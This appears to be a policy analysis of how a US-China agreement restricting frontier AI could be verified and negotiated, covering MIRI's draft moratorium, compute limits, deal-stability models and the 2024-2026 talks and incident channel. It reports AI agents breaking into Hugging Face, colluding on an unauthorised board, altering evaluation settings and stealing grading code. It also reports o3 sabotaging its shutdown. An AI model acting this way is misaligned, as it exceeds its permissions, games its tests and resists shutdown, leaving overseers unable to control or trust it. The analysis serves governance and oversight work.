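Limits on chips become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore also ban research that improves frontier AI. In a paper, Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible measures for checking whether anyone is doing banned research, but leaves open exactly what governments should ban.

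Much research is hard to detect because it needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone who wanted to be sure of a new method would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

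The checks that look most practical apply to publicly known companies. Inspectors could use an AI system to read a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that no person would see trade secrets. They would have to check that the company had given the system all its code and had not found a way to fool it. Auditors could also work inside the company full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also monitor requests to AI models for signs of banned research.

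Inspecting large training runs at declared sites may be the most useful check. If the code contained a method that could advance frontier AI and that nobody had used before the ban, inspectors would ask where it came from. A secret laboratory could still discover such methods through small experiments, but it would risk exposure by using them on the largest clusters, which would limit how much it gained.

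A ban would also have some effect even without detection, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this speculative. This estimate probably fits independent researchers and companies better than a government programme whose staff believe they are serving their country.

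Automating AI research could undo much of this. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts. There are perhaps tens of thousands of these experts in the world, and the absence of a few hundred would attract attention. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban as well, and is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify. A government could also use the checks to suppress legitimate research or monitor its critics.

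### How verification could become impossible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett describes 15 developments that could cause this and judges how easily governments could reverse each. Barnett considers companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections reversible, and the spread of chips to unknown places difficult to reverse. Five developments, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse.

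As algorithms improve, a cheat needs fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster rate. A cheat would then need 290 chips instead of 29,000. One server with eight chips would be enough after about seven and a half years at the slower rate, or two years at the faster rate.

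Restrictions on research could greatly delay the fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. Parshall's calculation of the longest worthwhile run assumes that efficiency under an agreement would improve by 50 percent a year, and at that rate the fall would take about 11 years. Small projects may also benefit less than these rates suggest, because some of the most important improvements work much better in large training runs.

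A model is harder to control once it exists. Training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. If a dangerous model got out, inspectors would have to find and monitor even very small clusters.

The argument assumes that governments want to be highly confident that nobody is training a dangerous model. A government content to rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports would lose much less if chips spread. The argument also assumes that making a dangerous model will continue to require a large training run for some time. If small clusters are already enough, it is too late for a limit on large ones.

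Barnett also assumes that today's models are not yet dangerous, so people could keep using them under an agreement. But the paper counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more harmful one. Anthropic already uses its models heavily in AI research, and Moonshot has published the weights of a model only about three months behind the best. Either these models do not help enough to count as dangerous, or the easiest time for an agreement has already passed.

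Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes the claim hard to test, since someone could have said in any recent year that the window was closing. The case for starting to register chips is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, another year's delay would more than double the unregistered compute that inspectors would later have to find.

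## What a deal would restrict, and why each side would sign it

How much inspectors would have to find depends on what an agreement restricts. Proposals for a deal between the United States and China range from a promise to report accidents, which would require no register of chips, to a ban on large training runs, which would require a register of nearly every chip.

### Four kinds of restriction

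| What the deal requires | What would count as a violation | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice of incidents** | Keeping quiet, past a deadline, about an AI system that escaped control or attacked outsiders | Incidents with an outside victim |
| **No use of AI for certain acts** | An AI-run attack on a power grid, or letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Attacks, but hardly ever who or what decides on a launch |
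| **Slower or smaller training** | Training above a compute limit, or using a new model for AI research before a waiting period ends | Large clusters, but not which model the researchers are using |
| **No superintelligence** | Unauthorised training above a low limit, hidden chips or banned research | Large sites, but few small ones |

Agreeing to notify each other of incidents would be the smallest concession, since it limits nothing either side does. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), they also tried to hack into the system that graded their work. OpenAI would have struggled to hide an attack on another company, but a laboratory could more easily conceal an escape that stayed inside its own network. The governments would also have to agree on how serious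 a near miss must be before it has to be reported. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to share their worries about losing control of AI at talks planned for September, and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

Bans on particular uses depend heavily on their wording. An existing treaty protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which leaves out lasers that blind people but were built for something else. The same wording would leave a much bigger gap in a ban on AI systems for hacking, because a general-purpose model can hack without being designed to. Banning the attack itself closes that gap, but the victim still has to prove who ordered the attack.

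The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026 called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, another Washington think tank. They did not ask for an immediate limit. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. These steps would not slow anyone down, but they would save time if the governments later decided to act, because some of the verification equipment will take years to develop.

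The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules, partly because these would also slow China, and extending them abroad later.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he believes an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk.

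His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, examine its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal problems and would need government support.
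3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

A breach of a speed limit would be harder to define than a company shutting its evaluators out, which would be an obvious breach. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI takes over the work of building better AI. To enforce it, officials would need to measure how much of the research AI is doing, and companies already use AI for much of it.

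Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, because he thinks holding back altogether would hand AI to authoritarian powers. Anthropic had argued in May that democracies already have a large advantage in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. On this view, the lead provides time for safety work, and export controls protect the lead.

Amodei wants a year or two, but he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, and Raschka's figure for public models is about three months. Coordination among democracies could therefore provide that much time only if China slowed down too. Lifland makes a similar objection and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American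 developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". In Bauschard's view, Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the United States might not be able to control it either. This is a good objection to seeking a permanent lead, but it is weaker for cyber operations, where being a few months ahead could let a country repair its software before a rival attacks it.

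### MIRI's draft moratorium

The strictest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so their draft limits the compute that goes into training:

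| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model** | Banned |

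The upper limit is well below the compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not improve them much.

Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the upper limit. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could keep their large data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

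A violation could therefore be as small as an undeclared rack of 17 H100s. The draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not excuse a secret training run by claiming another purpose.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign this today. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement. Governments could also phase in the register. For example, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents could come under monitoring in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

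Scher and colleagues also acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would go without more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They argue that a race would be worse for liberty, because it could leave perhaps ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

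The draft, like Barnett's argument about the closing window, depends on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, the draft's compute limits may no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models.

### Why the country in second place would sign

A freeze preserves the leader's advantage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be prepared to "throttle" China's AI and use that threat to get a deal in which both slow down. The most obvious way to do this would be to tighten limits on chips, chipmaking equipment, and Chinese customers' access to American data centres and models.

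The threat of chip restrictions has some force because Huawei's output is still so far below Nvidia's that China could not wait them out for a year or two. Beijing could still reply that it no longer needs American chips, since Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s.

China could also retaliate. During the 2025 tariff dispute, it restricted exports of rare earth metals, which manufacturers everywhere need for magnets. American leaders would then have to decide whether a slower AI race was worth a wider trade war, and Chinese leaders would know the Americans might back down.

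The hardest objection to answer is that Washington might accept China's concession and keep its chip restrictions anyway. American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and a president could restore the limits after China had slowed down. The United States could release chips in stages as inspectors confirmed each Chinese step, so that neither side had to concede much before the other did. Without an arrangement like this, Beijing might see the restrictions as proof that America meant to hold China back whatever it did, and race harder.

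Being behind matters less under a moratorium than under a slowdown. If both countries only slow down, the leader still expects to reach superintelligence first. Under a moratorium neither country reaches it, and the follower loses only the chance to overtake. A moratorium requires more restraint, but it might be easier for China, as the follower, to accept.

### How growing compute shortens a deal

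Even a deal that both sides want to sign may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI systems but their stocks of chips keep growing. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster.

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, it would take the follower 12 months to catch up, because there is less to learn as the gap narrows. For a follower whose own research moves at a constant speed a and that closes a share δ of the gap G each month, the time is:

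catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts two years in needs 5.7 months.

The follower's temptation depends on what each outcome is worth. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the deal, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late. A cheat that the other side catches in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32 percent. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 percent:

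| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the deal after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example, the deal stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when its value falls below 1.0, the value of a race. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. A two-month delay in restarting development after an alarm would shorten the deal to 10.9 months. The deal would last 25.5 months if both countries also committed to the same safety research, because they would gain more by keeping it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much better terms than those in Gan's example.

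A follower catches up faster when its compute is closer to the leader's. One with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a deal easier to keep, and offering China more chips in return for signing would weaken that advantage.

A deal also ends sooner if it preserves one country's lead. In Gan's example, each country would get half of the control over AI in a race. If the leader would instead get 55 percent and the deal preserved that share, the follower would gain less from signing and the deal would last only 10.8 months. By the same formulas, a deal that gave each side half would last about 18 months and still leave the leader better off than a race would. Throttling can therefore help produce a lasting deal only if the terms offer China more than it would get from racing under those restrictions.

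Time is running out because compute keeps growing, so governments could gain time by limiting the supply of chips. MIRI's draft would allow the United States and China to cap annual chip production for this reason.

In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leading country alone. The advantage of a deal is that it allows a longer pause, and a 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If both have to finish their programmes, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

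Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. A 32 percent chance of being caught may deter a rational government, but 68 percent of attempts would still succeed, so a government that feared even one success would want far more monitoring.

### Breakout, penalties and states outside the deal

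MIRI's draft leaves the chips intact, so a government breaking the agreement could seize a declared site and start training. If everyone had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option so that people could keep using existing AI. Gathering the chips in known places would at least make them easier to monitor and, in an emergency, to disable.

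Penalties in the draft begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project. These are plausible against a small country. Against the United States or China, the most credible penalty is for the other to resume its own development, though even that threat may not be credible. Gan finds that resuming makes sense only if the influence a country would recover outweighs the extra cost and danger of a race. When Gan uses the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from the simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat to resume becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the deal can then hold until month 10.4.

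Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could apparently each block challenge inspections of their own sites. An executive council, made up at first of those two countries, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and decide alone whether to respond.

A government can also leave openly. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires three months' notice. In January 2003, North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that the rest of the period had already passed in 1993, before it suspended an earlier withdrawal. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would need a notice period longer than the time the other parties would need to restart restricted work, and inspectors would have to stay until that period ended. Production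 caps would also help, because a country that left would have fewer spare chips.

States outside the deal could also undo it, though more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries paused. Under their draft, members could trade AI chips with each other fairly freely but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else, which gives other countries a reason to join. The NPT has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it. One such exception would defeat a moratorium on superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

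### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all such agreements. They want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

Dodge and Hochberg first argue that China and the United States want different world orders, and they quote the strategist Colin Gray's view that such adversaries cannot agree on meaningful limits. However, Washington and Moscow also wanted different world orders, and the INF and START treaties still led to large reductions in missiles. A treaty requires a shared interest in avoiding one particular danger. Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they say that China will join only if it expects to benefit. The same is true of the United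 States, and both can benefit if the alternative is a dangerous race.

Dodge and Hochberg next argue that China intends to cheat. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements. China's 2015 promise on cyber theft gives them some support, but it had no inspections. Under MIRI's draft, a monitored training run in China could not start without an American inspector's approval. The argument is a strong reason to refuse a deal that depends on Chinese enforcement, but it does not show that China could evade a deal with foreign inspectors, though China might do so by using a covert site.

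They also think China favours limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. China would gain if the United States complied and China did not. If both sides froze, the gap would remain, which is why Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. The objection therefore holds only if China could cheat without being caught.

Their technical argument is that AI is a general-purpose capability with nothing for inspectors to count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and they say that computing time, weights, talent and electricity are all poorly suited to inspections or ceilings. This is largely right about weights and about how people use models. It is much less convincing about chips, which their own policy depends on controlling. They cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers who rent restricted chips in the cloud as evidence that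 enforcement has gaps. Those gaps would also weaken a policy of denial, which has to work without help from Beijing.

Dodge and Hochberg warn that a treaty could spread the technology it was meant to control. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared nuclear knowledge for civil use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to obtain technology and write rules that delay whichever country leads in AI. An agreement that only limited training would not require anyone to share technology. The warning does apply to deals that reward members with hardware. MIRI's draft is one of these, although it would require both the United States and China to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment.

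Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. By their own account, other governments knew what Germany was doing but lacked the will to respond, and an AI agreement could fail through the same lack of enforcement. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the INF, START and New START treaties. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about Soviet weapons. The missile treaties made it easier by opening bases to inspectors and protecting spy satellites from interference. American confidence about Russian warheads fell after inspections stopped.

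Dodge and Hochberg's final premise is that the best defence against advanced AI is better AI. But they also describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. They conclude that any attempt to control AI systems may have to treat them as actors in their own right. A faster American programme would not remove that danger, and it would leave less time to deal with it. Even if speed is the only way to stay ahead of China, the United States still needs a way to keep control of what it builds, and they do not offer one.

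## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, though they had also endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. An American official reported a wider understanding about military AI. None of the proposed limits on training had become policy.

These steps commit the two governments to different degrees. In a dialogue, officials exchange views without making commitments. A declaration states a principle that both sides accept, usually without a way to check whether they follow it. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting what either side can build. Arms control limits weapons or other military capabilities, or how states use them.

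| Date and place | What the governments did | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2024, Geneva** | Officials met to discuss the risks of AI | Dialogue |
| **November 2024, Lima** | The presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| **September 2026, Washington** | The two sides set up a regular AI dialogue | Dialogue |
| **September 2026, Washington** | They agreed to create a channel for AI incidents | Confidence-building measure, with no public sign yet that it works |
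| **November 2026, Shenzhen** | The presidents agreed, by the American account, that humans must be involved in major military actions | At most a declaration |

The two statements on human control come closest to arms control, because they concern how states use weapons. But neither came with definitions, inspections or penalties, and a government could break either one without outsiders noticing.

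### The talks and the statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to lead in setting rules. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

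On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words. The United States had already adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022, so the statement added little to US commitments, but it was the first time the two countries had made it together.

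The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries remain free to let AI interpret radar warnings, choose targets or draft the options that a leader sees. A leader with only a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve what the system recommends.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI returned to the presidents' agenda in 2026. On 24 July, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing wanted to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but did not say what the consensus was. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, discussed AI in New York. China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within those talks.

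The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also in charge of AI. Both have direct access to their presidents, but a trade dispute could interrupt their work on AI. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents extended it by only two months.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

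| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| **The dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| **Its purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **The channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

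The two accounts agree on the substance and differ slightly on the date. They also differ on the name. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" need not involve a system more capable than people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term. But the Chinese text kept "AI", and on 26 September the Foreign Ministry said only that China respected the American wording. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

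The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. It would not be specific to AI, but it could help if an AI system caused a military incident. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such arrangements suggested an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents.

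### Whether the November round took place

After the New York talks, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). The two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

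In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel was still a plan at that point. A Chinese report on the speech, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), describes it as something Washington hoped to build with Beijing.

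As of 5 December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the November round took place, and no result had appeared. The law professor Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two countries had scheduled their next dialogue for that month, but he did not say that they had held it.

Officials may still have talked about AI. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, and the official Chinese account of the meeting there, by the state news agency Xinhua, lists He Lifeng among those present. The two could have discussed AI there and counted it as the promised round. According to the same account, the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might include AI. Governments also keep some talks private. But a round that settled how the channel would work would have been an easy success to announce, so the lack of an announcement suggests that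 officials settled little.

### The understanding reported after Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the presidents met, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
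- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These rules would allow different things. Some warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. If a human must be involved in every military decision, letting AI control such a gun would break the rule. If the rule covers only major actions, the gun is probably allowed. If it covers only the launch of an operation, AI could choose every target once a general had given the order to begin.

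"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in 2024. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer-generated list is involved in each strike but hardly controls it.

Beijing had not publicly confirmed the understanding by early December. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. That fits what Bessent described, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, and Xi's words could equally apply to a chatbot or a power grid. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

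Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. China accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Xi had little reason to object to a wider one that nobody can check. But until Beijing publishes its own version, the understanding rests on one official's summary of a private meeting, and China could later say it had agreed to something narrower.

### Testing the channel on the Hugging Face break-in

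The two governments still have much to decide about the incident channel, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when the agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

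Suppose the channel had existed in July, and OpenAI had just discovered what its agents were doing. Whether Washington should have alerted Beijing depends on what counts as an incident, and Stan points out that the White House did not define the word. American officials have described the channel's purpose in several ways. Before the summit, according to Stan, they proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. In September he had also mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors as risks the two governments should discuss. For comparison, the last row of the table adds a narrower rule that neither government has publicly proposed.

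| Possible trigger | The attack on Hugging Face | The five agents inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **A threat to national security** | Arguable | Probably not |
| **A serious incident involving a country's own models** | Yes | Arguable |
| **Agents out of control** | Yes | Yes |
| **Harm inside the other country** | Only if it affected Chinese users | No |

A low threshold would produce more warnings, including many about minor faults, and each would give a rival some information about an American laboratory. A high threshold would probably have excluded the five agents inside OpenAI's network, although their behaviour may have been a better warning of what a more capable system could do.

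The channel connects governments, but in July the first people able to see what the agents were doing were at a private company, OpenAI. For the American government to use the channel, OpenAI would have had to recognise the problem and give the right officials enough detail to act on. Neither government's September text requires companies to do this. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

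Open-weight models make the question harder. If a criminal in a third country used Moonshot's Kimi to attack an American hospital, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but Moonshot and Beijing might not know about it, and the hospital would probably find out first. A rule that each side reports on its own models would work much better for models that companies keep on their own servers.

If Beijing had received a notice in July, it could have told Chinese companies to check what they had downloaded from Hugging Face and to look for similar intrusions. This would have helped companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which distribute their models through the platform. How much Chinese engineers could do would depend on how detailed the notice was. A list of the flaws the agents had exploited would help them repair their systems, but it would also show a rival what OpenAI's unreleased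 models could do, and perhaps how to use the same flaws to break into American companies. The sender would have only hours to resolve this trade-off between transparency and security.

A notice could matter most if the agents had attacked a Chinese company, because Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American intelligence operation. As an illustration with invented numbers, Beijing might consider the two explanations equally likely and expect Washington to send a notice after 90 percent of accidents, but also to falsely claim an accident after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. Receiving a notice would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50 to 25 percent, while receiving none would raise it to about 88 percent. A notice can therefore calm a crisis, but if both sides expect the channel to work, a delay by a company in reporting or an official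 in calling can make the crisis worse.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The 2015 agreement on cyber theft broke down even though it provided for a hotline.

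Even a well-run channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri calls the channel a good first step and thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a move toward this, although it would not require anyone to use those methods.

### What each government wants from the talks

Xi has called for human control of AI at both of his autumn meetings with Trump. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he did so in Washington in September, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. China's public position is more favourable to cooperation, but it commits Beijing to very little, because Xi has not said which systems humans must control or what a Chinese company would have to stop doing.

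Trump has agreed to discuss AI risks with China but rejects global regulation of AI. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, he wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both reports can be right, since he could welcome business deals or an exchange of information and still oppose rules.

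His officials take much the same position. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent has done more than anyone else in the administration to set up the talks, and he also says that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He sees no conflict between this and the understanding on military AI, because requiring a human to approve an attack does not slow anyone's research. He is right, but this also means the understanding does nothing to slow the AI race.

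The administration has put more effort into an arrangement with American companies. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety controls and audits that Gan expects to have little effect on speed. The White House says Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, considers the accord better than waiting for an international agreement.

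Sacks has a point about timing, since six companies in one country can start auditing their models long before two rival governments agree on what inspectors may see. But the accord does not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek, and it gives Beijing no evidence that American companies are holding back. It is also voluntary, so a company that feared falling behind could leave. The United States can pursue both the accord and an agreement with China. If the audits led companies to report failures to the government quickly, those reports could supply the information that the incident channel needs. An audit system that worked at home would also give American negotiators something tested to propose abroad.

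Bessent seems to expect companies to restrain themselves. He told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a swarm of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. Many of the laboratories' employees disagree, as their July statement shows.

### Unofficial dialogues and international forums

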